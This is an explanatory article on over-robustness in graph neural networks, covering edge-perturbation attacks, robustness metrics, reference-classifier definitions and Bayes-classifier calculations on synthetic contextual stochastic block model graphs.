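# Over-robustness in graph neural networks

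## Node classification on graphs and how its robustness is tested

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies an item using its own description and those of the items it links to. A common test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers on seven subjects. The model has to predict a paper's subject from its words and its citation links to other papers. Suppose someone replaces a paper's citations one by one until its subject is more likely to be theory than neural networks. A GNN that still predicts "neural networks" is over-robust at that paper, because its prediction has stayed the same although the right answer has changed.

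In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) introduced the notion of over-robustness for graphs and measured it on synthetic data, where one can compute the right answer. The usual robustness tests count every prediction that stays the same under attack as a success, so they count an over-robust model's errors as successes.

### Graphs, features and neighbours

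A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. In Cora, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation, though most work on Cora ignores the direction of citations. Each paper also has features, a list of 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in it. A social network can also be represented as a graph, with accounts as nodes and friendships as edges. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) note that attackers would have good reason to deceive systems that detect fake accounts and fake news.

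The degree of a node is the number of neighbours it has. Most nodes in citation networks have a low degree. In the version of Cora that Gosch and colleagues describe, which has 5,278 edges, a paper has 3.90 neighbours on average, and 3.16 of those belong to its own class. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. It makes the edges useful for classification, because a paper whose neighbours are mostly about theory is probably about theory too.

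The best-known GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed. It consists of layers, and each layer replaces a node's list of numbers with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. For a node $i$ the new list is

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j W\Big)$$

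The sum runs over node $i$ and all its neighbours. In the first layer, $h_j$ is the feature list of node $j$. $W$ is a table of trained weights that all nodes share, and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one, because the layer treats every node as its own neighbour. The sum is only loosely an average, because its weights need not add up to one unless the neighbours have the same degree as the node.

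Suppose a paper has two citation links and each of its two neighbours also has two. Every $d$ is then 3, so the paper's own words and those of each neighbour enter with weight 1/3. If an attacker adds a link to a third paper, on another subject, that already had two links, the added paper's words enter with weight 1/4, the same weight that the original paper's own words now have. The words of the old neighbours enter with about 0.29 each.

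Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so the prediction for a node also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the result into one score per class, with the scores adding up to one.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the same formula without the sum over neighbours. It multiplies the node's own features by learned weights and uses no edges, so changing edges cannot alter its answer. Ignoring the edges also makes it a poor classifier on this kind of data. With 20 labelled papers per subject to learn from, Kipf and Welling measured an accuracy on Cora of 55.1% for the MLP and 81.5% for the GCN. Label propagation (LP), an older method that spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the papers' words, reached 68.0%. The edges in Cora therefore carry a great deal of information about a paper's class. An attacker can exploit this by changing edges, but it is also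 the reason to suspect that changing enough of them changes the correct class.

### What an attacker may change

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of attacks on such models, and much of the later vocabulary comes from it. An evasion attack leaves the trained model fixed and changes the graph on which it makes predictions. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data. Some attackers want one particular node misclassified, while others want to lower accuracy across the whole graph, as in the poisoning attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). An attack on a single node can be direct, changing that node's own edges, or it can work through other nodes that the attacker controls.

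Every attack needs a limit, since an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph can obtain any answer. The common limit is a budget, usually written $\Delta$, on the number of edges that the attacker adds or removes. This number is called the $\ell_0$ norm of the difference between the original and modified graphs. Every edge counts equally, whether it links to a paper on a closely related topic or an unrelated one. The graphs within the budget form the perturbation set, from which the attacker picks the most harmful.

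A local budget limits the number of changes at one node. Zügner and colleagues set it at the node's degree plus two, reasoning that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. Gosch and colleagues tested budgets from a single edge up to the same limit. For a paper with three citations, the limit is five changes, which is enough to delete all three and add two links to papers in another field.

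A global budget limits the total number of edge changes across the whole graph, typically to a few per cent of its edges. Without a local limit, this still allows large changes around individual nodes. Five per cent of the edges in Cora is 263 changes, and the attacker can concentrate them where they do most damage, on nodes that have about four neighbours each. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, called perturbation sets with only a global limit unrealistic and built the first attack on many nodes at once that respects both a global and a local limit.

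The same paper raised a problem with transductive testing, in which the test nodes are already in the training graph without their labels. In inductive testing, they join the graph after training. Cora and the other standard datasets are traditionally used for transductive testing, where an evasion attack makes little sense. A model could store the clean training graph and use it at test time in place of whatever graph it receives. No attacker could then change its predictions, and its accuracy on clean data would stay the same, although it would have learned nothing about resisting attacks. Something similar had happened with an earlier defence that trained GNNs on attacked graphs. Most of its reported gain came from a separate step that used one model's predictions for the clean test nodes to train a second model. Inductive testing prevents this, and the 2023 measurements of over-robustness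 on synthetic graphs use it throughout, with evasion attacks that change only the edges of the node under test.

Test results also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a weaker attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, usually called a surrogate, and attacks it in the hope that the same changes will also fool the model under test. An adaptive attack directly targets the model under test, including any defence built into it. The difference is large enough that earlier evaluations of defences against edge changes were too optimistic, according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023).

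### Three ways to keep score

Robust accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has used the full budget. In their 2018 experiments, Zügner and colleagues attacked selected papers in Cora-ML, a citation network, allowing changes to both words and edges and retraining the model afterwards. A GCN classified 90% of these papers correctly on the clean graph and 1% after a direct attack with a budget equal to the paper's degree plus two. When the attacker could act only through five of the paper's neighbours, accuracy was 67%. Adding random links to papers of other classes reduced accuracy to 61%, so much of the drop to 1% was due to the attacker's choice of edges.

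Robust accuracy depends on the budget the tester chooses. A finer measure is the number of changes a prediction withstands, which the tester finds by raising the budget one edge at a time until the prediction changes. Gosch and colleagues divide this number by the node's degree, so a value of 0.5 means that the prediction withstands half as many edge changes as the node has neighbours. Either way, the result is an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack might have needed fewer changes. A weak attack therefore makes every model look more robust than it is.

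The classification margin measures how close a prediction is to tipping over. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the score that the model gives class $c$ at node $v$, and $y$ is the correct class. If a model gives "theory" 0.6 and its nearest rival 0.3 at a theory paper, the margin is 0.3, and a negative margin means that the model is wrong. Attackers use the margin too. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that attacks with a global budget often wasted it on nodes which the model already got wrong, because the standard training loss goes on rising there. Objectives that concentrate on nodes with a margin near zero could double the strength of the attack.

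### The attacks in use

Searching all possible changes to a graph is infeasible. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could link or unlink, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the budget. Every practical attack therefore avoids this full search, and the following attacks recur in work on over-robustness.

- Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, strips the GCN of its non-linear step to obtain a simple surrogate, on which it can compute the effect of each change exactly, and then makes the most damaging change again and again until the budget runs out.
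- DICE, which Waniek and colleagues published in 2018, removes links to nodes of the same class at random and adds links to nodes of other classes; Gosch and colleagues use only the additions.
- SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), also attacks a simplified surrogate, but searches only a small part of the graph around the target.
- PR-BCD, from Geisler and colleagues, gives each possible edge in a random block a probability of changing, adjusts these probabilities along the gradient of the model's loss, keeps the promising edges and draws the rest of the block afresh.
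- GR-BCD, from the same paper, is the greedy version of PR-BCD, and Gosch and colleagues run it directly on the model under test, which makes it adaptive.
- The $\ell_2$-weak attack links the target to those nodes of another class whose features are most similar to its own.
- The $\ell_2$-strong attack links it to the least similar ones.

PR-BCD and GR-BCD use random blocks to save memory. An attack that keeps track of every pair of nodes needs around 20 gigabytes for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. Using random blocks, Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes.

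The last two attacks come from Gosch and colleagues and need only the features and the classes, not a model. The weaker one is used to find over-robust examples. It links a paper to similar-looking papers from a different class. Each such link changes a GNN's average over neighbours very little, so the model tends to keep its prediction even as the number of neighbours from the wrong class grows.

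### The assumption behind the tests

All the scores above rest on the assumption that a change within the budget does not alter the node's correct class. A changed prediction is a mistake, and an unchanged one a success, only if this assumption holds.

The assumption came to graphs from work on images, where an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice and anyone can check by eye that the picture still shows a cat. Zügner and colleagues gave two reasons why this check fails for graphs. First, an edge is either present or absent, so changes can't be arbitrarily small. If a paper has a single citation, removing that one edge removes its whole neighbourhood. Second, nobody can inspect a graph of thousands of nodes by eye. Zügner and colleagues added a statistical test that requires the graph's degree distribution to stay nearly the same after the attack. The test can show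 that the graph as a whole still looks ordinary, but not whether a particular node still belongs to its class.

The "right class" of a paper, in the sense of Gosch and colleagues, is the one supported by the information the classifier has, which is only a list of words and a list of links. This can differ from the paper's actual subject, which a person could determine by reading it and which added citations don't change. If a paper has a handful of words about neural networks and three links to theory papers, how strongly the links count as evidence against the words depends on how often papers in the whole collection link across subjects and on how well words separate the subjects. A person can't judge either of these by looking only at the node and its edges.

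## What over-robustness is, and what it is not

Calling a model over-robust requires a rule that gives a node's correct class both before and after an attack. Gosch and colleagues call this rule the reference classifier. The idea goes back to *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), which deals mostly with images. For images, the reference is human vision, so the correct class stays the same if people see the same object before and after the change. For synthetic graphs, the reference can be the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class given the process that generated the data.

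Suggala and colleagues argued that the usual definition of robustness had led researchers to see a conflict between robustness and accuracy where there need not be one. The definition requires a classifier to give the same answer everywhere near an image. If two nearly identical images belong to different classes, a classifier that gets both right must switch its answer somewhere between them, and this correct switch counts as a weakness under the definition.

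### The two definitions

Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the clean graph and $\tilde G$ a changed graph from the perturbation set. Let $f(G)_v$ be the class that $f$ gives to node $v$. Gosch and colleagues define two kinds of changed graph, each by three conditions.

| Condition | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Before the attack | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ | $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$ |
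| (ii) The right class | $g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$ | $g(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$ |
| (iii) The model's answer | $f(\tilde G)_v \neq g(G)_v$ | $f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v$ |

Condition (i) requires the model to be right on the clean graph, meaning that it agrees with the reference. A model that is wrong there has made an ordinary error, which accuracy already counts. The reference can differ from a node's recorded label, because even the Bayes classifier misclassifies some nodes, such as a neural-network paper whose words and links are more typical of theory. A model that makes the same mistake still meets condition (i).

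Conventional tests leave out condition (ii) because they assume that the right class stays the same. Condition (iii) compares the model's new answer with the old right class. The model makes an error if it drops the old class while that class is still right, or keeps it after the right class has changed.

A changed graph cannot be both an adversarial and an over-robust example for the same node, clean graph and reference $g$, because $g$ either changes its answer or doesn't. The perturbation set of a single node can still contain both. For example, a GNN might change a correct answer after one link to a very unusual paper, yet keep it after five links to similar-looking papers from another field.

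With two classes, the definitions cover every way a model that starts out right can go wrong, but with more classes they miss some errors. If a paper's correct class changes from neural networks to theory and the model's prediction changes from neural networks to genetic algorithms, the model is wrong, but the changed graph is neither adversarial nor over-robust. This could happen on Cora, which has seven classes, but not on the two-class synthetic graphs of 2023.

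A model is over-robust at a node if the perturbation set contains at least one over-robust example for that node. Over-robustness therefore depends on the perturbation budget as well as the model. The definition is binary, so measuring how much of a model's robustness is excessive requires a separate metric.

### Cases that test the definitions

A paper might have five citation links and words that favour neither neural networks nor theory. If the reference assigns it the subject of most of the papers it links to, while a GNN predicts "theory" only when all five are theory papers, the two disagree when three or four are theory papers.

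If the paper starts with five links to neural-network papers, the reference classifier and the GNN both classify it as "neural networks". After an attacker replaces three of these links with links to theory papers, the reference classifier switches to "theory" but the GNN doesn't, so the changed graph is an over-robust example. If the paper starts with five links to theory papers, replacing one makes the GNN switch to "neural networks" while the right class is still "theory", so the changed graph is an adversarial example. The two cases start from different graphs, but the graphs with three or four theory links are the same in both.

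Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had described this symmetry for images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The same misclassified image can show that a model is too sensitive or not sensitive enough, depending on which original it is compared with.

Over-robustness is distinct from adversarial vulnerability, and adversarial attacks that start from the other class may not find all of it. One reason is that testers can change only a limited number of links. A tester who starts from five theory links and may replace only one learns that the GNN is wrong at four theory links, but not that it is also wrong at three. Starting from the neural-network side with a budget of three replacements reveals the error at three, the other end of the region.

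Data may also be missing on one side. Suppose papers with these words and mostly theory links almost never occur. Then an attack has no theory paper to start from, and the GNN passes every adversarial test. Only an attack that starts from a neural-network paper exposes the fault. Gosch and colleagues use this case to explain why some models in their experiments had both high adversarial robustness and high over-robustness. They add that rare inputs still matter when safety is at stake.

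This symmetry does not hold for a constant classifier, which gives every node the same class whatever the graph. If it always predicts "neural networks", condition (i) limits the analysis to nodes for which that class is correct. Condition (iii) of the adversarial definition then requires the prediction to change, which it never does, so the classifier has no adversarial examples on any graph (Proposition 1 of Gosch and colleagues). Yet every change that turns a neural-network paper into a theory paper is an over-robust example for it, and no choice of starting point turns these into adversarial examples. A score based only on adversarial examples would rate this classifier as perfect, just like one that always predicts the correct class.

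### Whether robustness costs accuracy

With these definitions Gosch and colleagues could revisit the supposed conflict between robustness and accuracy. They consider a training graph whose labels are all known, which one new node then joins. $L(f)$ is the probability that $f$ misclassifies the new node, $L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)$ the probability that the perturbation set contains an adversarial example for it, and $L_{\text{over}}(f,g)$ the same for an over-robust example. Training for accuracy and robustness together then means solving

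$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}}\; L(f) + \lambda\big(\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and the weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are zero or more.

By Theorem 2, if the reference $g$ is a Bayes classifier and $\mathcal{H}$ also contains one, every solution is a Bayes classifier whatever the weights, so optimising for robustness in this sense does not reduce accuracy. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible $L$. Because it agrees with the reference, it never abandons a class that is still correct or keeps one that has become incorrect, so both robustness terms are zero, their minimum. Any classifier that disagrees with it on graphs of non-zero probability has a higher $L$, which lower robustness terms cannot offset. The proof also assumes that exact ties between classes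 have probability zero.

The result is close to true by construction, because its definition of robustness uses the most accurate possible classifier as the reference. It is interesting for its contrast with the conventional definition, under which Suggala and colleagues proved that weighting robustness heavily enough does produce less accurate classifiers, provided the perturbations cross the boundary between the true classes.

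They illustrated this with points spread over two squares, each at a distance of 1 from the midline between them. In one square 70% of the points belonged to the first class, and in the other 30% did, so the best achievable error was 30%. Training linear classifiers for robustness left the error at 30% as long as the perturbations were no larger than 1. With larger perturbations and a heavy weight on robustness, the error rose. A budget that allows an attacker to replace all of a paper's citations may well be too large in the same way.

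Theorem 2 relies on strong assumptions. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs are expressive enough to represent a Bayes classifier, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find one. Suggala and colleagues note that if the reference isn't a Bayes classifier, accuracy and robustness conflict again, because the accuracy term favours the Bayes classifier and the robustness term favours the reference. The parameter $\lambda$ then sets the trade-off. The Bayes classifier of a real citation network is unknown, so a reference for Cora would probably differ from it.

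Theorem 3 concerns minimising the robustness terms alone, without the accuracy term. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer disagrees with the reference on every clean graph, so condition (i) fails everywhere. The classifier therefore has no adversarial or over-robust examples, and both robustness terms are zero, which is perfect robustness. Yet its accuracy is the worst possible, at 10% if the Bayes classifier's is 90%.

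This problem arises because condition (i) excludes ordinary errors from the robustness count, so a model can improve its robustness score by being wrong on clean data. It also affects less extreme classifiers. A model that agrees with the reference on half of the nodes can have adversarial or over-robust examples on at most that half. A robustness rate over all nodes therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

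*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true class to stay the same, but it counts a wrong answer on the clean input as an adversarial example with a change of size zero. Under this definition, the contrary classifier would be vulnerable everywhere. The drawback is that a reader can't tell from a low score whether the model is fragile or just inaccurate.

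### The same failure in images

Image researchers had studied a closely related failure, called invariance-based adversarial examples. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, from its output to the exact input. Its output consists of the class scores and a remainder that classification ignores. They combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could change what an image showed while keeping all 1,000 scores the same.

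Their definition sets no limit on the size of the change and also covers a network's inner layers. Over-robustness concerns only the final class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a definition based on the final class needs a limit. Without one, any ordinary picture of a 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as an adversarial example for every 8 it gets right.

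Tramèr and colleagues therefore required the change to stay within a fixed bound. Otherwise their definition is almost the same as that of an over-robust example, with human labellers in place of the reference classifier. It also requires that people still recognise some class in the changed image. By contrast, the Bayes classifier on a graph always picks a class, even when a node's words and links provide almost no evidence for one.

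They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm found the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then copied groups of pixels from that image into the test image until the first digit resembled the second. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled both changed and unchanged digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

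When the attack limited the number of pixels it changed, it succeeded on 55 of the 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average in those 55. When it instead limited the change in each pixel's value to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37. Editing by hand under this second limit succeeded in 88% of cases.

The models most robust in the usual sense did worst. On images where the first attack succeeded, an ordinary network's output matched the new label people gave 80% of the time. The three networks most robust to changes in a few pixels matched it between 27% and 47% of the time.

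Another network had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the algorithm had changed within this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even where people no longer see the same digit.

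Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that training for robustness within a fixed bound makes this failure more common. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, so crude features can be good predictors. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 and is hard to alter with small changes, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

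In these experiments, the excess robustness within a bound came largely from training for robustness. Gosch and colleagues found over-robustness in GNNs that had no such training. This makes the graph result more surprising, and the explanation for MNIST doesn't directly apply to these GNNs.

### Attacked images that have changed class

Later work suggests that the standard bound for colour photographs, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, also lets some images change class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified each of the 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two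 of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The remaining invalid images showed nothing clear. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the model did. Leaving out the invalid images raised the model's score to 79.49%. The exact share is uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team.

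These images are not over-robust examples, because the model did change its answer, but they violate the same assumption that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged. If an attack turns a horse into a clear picture of another animal, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct, so it penalises a model that follows the change and rewards an over-robust model that does not.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect within the same bound. When people at a lecture chose from a short list of classes, most labelled an attacked picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the model did. This evidence is informal, and the short list may have helped them match the model's answers. Even so, evaluation practice has changed little. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting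 accuracy against perturbation size, but judges correctness by the original label at every size.

For some tasks, one can compute the right answer instead of asking people. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) studies game levels, where changing a single tile can make a solvable level unsolvable. An ideal classifier of solvability should react to such a change. For GNNs, *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses the task of counting small patterns in a graph, such as rings of four nodes, because one can calculate exactly how adding or removing an edge changes the correct count. No such exact rule determines the subject of a paper in a citation graph, which is why Gosch and colleagues turned to synthetic graphs with known probabilities.

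### Overstability in language models

The nearest term in language research is overstability, from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). An overstable model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with the question. Such a model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as much the same.

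Jia and Liang's experiment did not measure over-robustness, though it sounds similar. They ended a paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not contradict the correct answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean when the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

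The correct answer stayed the same but the model's answer changed, so these are adversarial examples by the definitions above. The model is too sensitive to an added sentence because it is not sensitive enough to the difference between two sentences.

Tests on numerical claims come closer. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) separates edits that make a true claim false from edits that leave it true. A model that still labels the claim true after an edit has made it false makes the same error as an over-robust GNN. Training on all types of edited claims reduced such errors, but models trained this way scored only 83% to 91% on edits that left a claim true, while the best model without this training scored 96.69%.

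### Failed attacks and over-smoothing

A model can also look robust because the attack on it was weak. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's score responds to small changes in the input. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, so the attacker searches in the wrong places. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. Such a model still has adversarial examples within the budget, and a better attack will find them.

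Once a tester has found a changed graph for which the model still predicts the old class even though the correct class has changed, a stronger attack can't make that prediction right. Over-robustness therefore can't disappear in this way. The two problems can occur together, and both inflate a conventional score. If a prediction stays the same after ten edge changes, the tester needs a stronger attack to check for the first problem and a reference classifier to check for over-robustness.

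Over-smoothing is also different from over-robustness, despite the similar name. A GNN with many layers averages over neighbours so often that the representations of different nodes can become too alike for the model to separate the classes. This lowers accuracy on clean graphs, and one can observe it without an attacker or reference classifier. In the extreme case, the network gives every node the same class and becomes the constant classifier of Proposition 1, which is over-robust at every correctly classified node whose correct class can change. But over-robustness doesn't require smoothing. An MLP doesn't average over neighbours, yet it is over-robust at every correctly classified node whose correct class an attacker can change through the edges.

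## When a change of edges changes the right class

Gosch and colleagues generated their synthetic graphs with the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which is standard in theoretical work on GNNs. Because its probabilities are known exactly, researchers can calculate how many edge changes it takes to alter a node's correct class.

### The recipe

The CSBM builds a graph one node at a time, in three steps.

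1. A fair coin decides which of two classes the node belongs to.
2. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution supplies the node's features. Both classes have the same spread $\sigma$, but one has its centre at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$.
3. The new node gets a link to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two share a class, and with a lower probability $q$ if they don't.

Running the three steps once more adds a test node to a finished training graph, which is what inductive testing requires.

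Gosch and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 nodes with 21 features each, $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$. Each class has about 500 nodes, so a node has on average about 3.2 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from the other. They chose these values to match Cora.

Gosch and colleagues varied $K$, the distance between the two class centres in units of $\sigma$, which controls how informative the features are. The best possible classifier that uses only features is right 50.8% of the time at $K = 0.1$, 76.5% at $K = 1.5$ and 99.3% at $K = 5$. The edges alone give 89.8% at every $K$. A classifier that uses both gets 89.7%, 93.1% and 99.8% at these three values, so at $K = 5$ the edges add almost nothing. They treat $K \leq 3$ as the range in which edges matter.

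The graph-generating model leaves out some features of real networks, such as the few nodes with very many links. A variant can reproduce any distribution of degrees, but it requires every node's expected degree in advance, so it has no rule for adding a new node. As a check, Gosch and colleagues repeated their main measurements with a different model, in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, and got comparable results.

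### Adding up the evidence

To find the more likely class, the Bayes classifier uses the node's features, its edges and the known classes of all the training nodes. Because the coin is fair, neither class has a head start, and it is enough to compare how probable the observed features and edges would be under each class. Once the class is given, the features and the individual edges are independent of one another. Their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add up. The log-odds of class $y$ against the other class $y'$ are

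$$\Lambda_v = \ln\frac{P(x_v \mid y)}{P(x_v \mid y')} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(a_{vi} \mid y, y_i)}{P(a_{vi} \mid y', y_i)}$$

Here $x_v$ is the features of node $v$, $y_i$ is the class of node $i$, and $a_{vi}$ is 1 if $v$ and $i$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The Bayes classifier predicts $y$ when the sum is positive.

For two bell curves of equal spread, the feature term is $2\,\mu_y \cdot x_v / \sigma^2$, where $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$. Each centre lies $K\sigma/2$ from the midpoint between the classes. For a node whose features are exactly at its class centre, the feature term is therefore $2(K\sigma/2)^2/\sigma^2 = K^2/2$, which is 0.5 at $K = 1$, 1.125 at $K = 1.5$ and 12.5 at $K = 5$.

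A link to a node of class $y$ has probability $p$ if $v$ belongs to $y$ and $q$ if it doesn't, so it contributes $\ln(p/q)$. A missing link to such a node is very weak evidence the other way and contributes $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, about $-0.005$. Adding the link replaces the second number with the first, which raises the sum by

$$w = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

A link to a node of the other class lowers it by the same amount. The hundreds of missing links nearly cancel out, because both classes have about the same number of nodes. A typical imbalance of 30 nodes shifts the total by about 0.15, a tenth of what one edge is worth. With $s$ neighbours from class $y$ and $o$ from the other class, what remains is

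$$\Lambda_v \approx \frac{2\,\mu_y \cdot x_v}{\sigma^2} + 1.44\,(s - o)$$

*AHSG* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reuses these graphs and gives the probabilities to more digits, 0.6326% and 0.1481%. These raise the weight of an edge to 1.46, which doesn't change any of the examples below.

A node at its class centre with $K = 1.5$ and a single neighbour, which belongs to the same class, has log-odds of 1.125 from its features plus 1.44 from the edge. The total is 2.565, or odds of about 13 to 1 for its class. If an attacker links the node to one of the other class, the two edges cancel, and the features alone give odds of about 3 to 1. A second such link brings the log-odds to $-0.315$, which makes the other class more likely. The semantic boundary, the number of edge changes at which the reference classifier changes its prediction, is two for this node.

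With three same-class neighbours, the node starts with a score of 5.445. Three links to the other class lower the score to 1.125, and a fourth changes the node's class. At $K = 1.5$, features at the class centre count for less than one edge, so the class changes as soon as links to the other class outnumber same-class links. At $K = 5$, the features count for almost nine edges, and the same node would not change class until the twelfth link to the other class.

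Few nodes sit exactly at the centre, so the feature term varies from node to node, with an average of $K^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $K$. At $K = 1.5$, features are worth more than one edge for about 42% of nodes and favour the wrong class for about 23%. If a node with three same-class neighbours has a feature term of $-1$, its class changes at the third hostile link, when it has three neighbours in each class.

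The change of class is also less abrupt than it sounds. At $-0.315$ the new class has a probability of 58%, so a model that keeps its old answer is wrong only slightly more often than it is right. One more hostile link raises the probability to 85%. Under the definition, both cases count equally as over-robust examples.

### Which edge changes count

According to Theorem 4 of Gosch and colleagues, the way to change the Bayes classifier's answer with the fewest edge changes is to add links to other-class nodes, remove links to same-class nodes, or mix the two in any order. This follows from the sum, because each of these changes lowers it by $w$, whatever the attacker has already done, and every other change to the node's edges raises it. The node with three same-class neighbours changes class after four additions, or after three removals and one addition. Removals alone aren't enough, because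 its features still favour the old class when no edges are left.

Every link the attacker adds to an other-class node counts equally towards changing the right class, whether that node is very typical of its class or has features like the target's own. This is because the Bayes classifier is already given the neighbour's class, so the neighbour's features add no information. The $\ell_2$-weak attack, whose links disturb a GNN very little, therefore needs the same number of links to change the right class as any other attack that only adds links to other-class nodes.

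Edges elsewhere in the graph don't enter the sum. If an attacker adds a link between two of the target's neighbours, a two-layer GCN may change its prediction, but the right class stays the same.

This simple addition works only because the model creates every edge independently. In a real citation network, a paper that cites one article on a topic often cites several related ones, so the third such citation adds less evidence than the first. The weight of a link also depends on the number of classes. In a two-class graph, half of all nodes share a given node's class, so a same-class link can easily occur by chance. A rough calculation with seven equally large classes and Cora's average numbers of neighbours gives a link a weight of about 3.2. The figure of 1.44 therefore applies to the synthetic graphs but not to Cora, even though the average degrees match.

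### How often a budget allows a change of class

Conventional tests rely on the assumption that changes within the budget don't change a node's right class. Gosch and colleagues used the Bayes classifier to check this. They linked each test node to as many nodes from other classes as the budget allowed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose most likely class then changed.

| Budget | $K = 1.0$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 3.0$ | $K = 5.0$ |
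|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 25.7 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 46.8 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 edges | 66.6 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree | 55.4 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row is the limit that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018. It does so badly at $K = 1.0$ because even a node that began with only same-class neighbours ends up with two more links to the other class than to its own, a deficit of 2.88 in the log-odds. Features outweigh that deficit for fewer than one node in a hundred.

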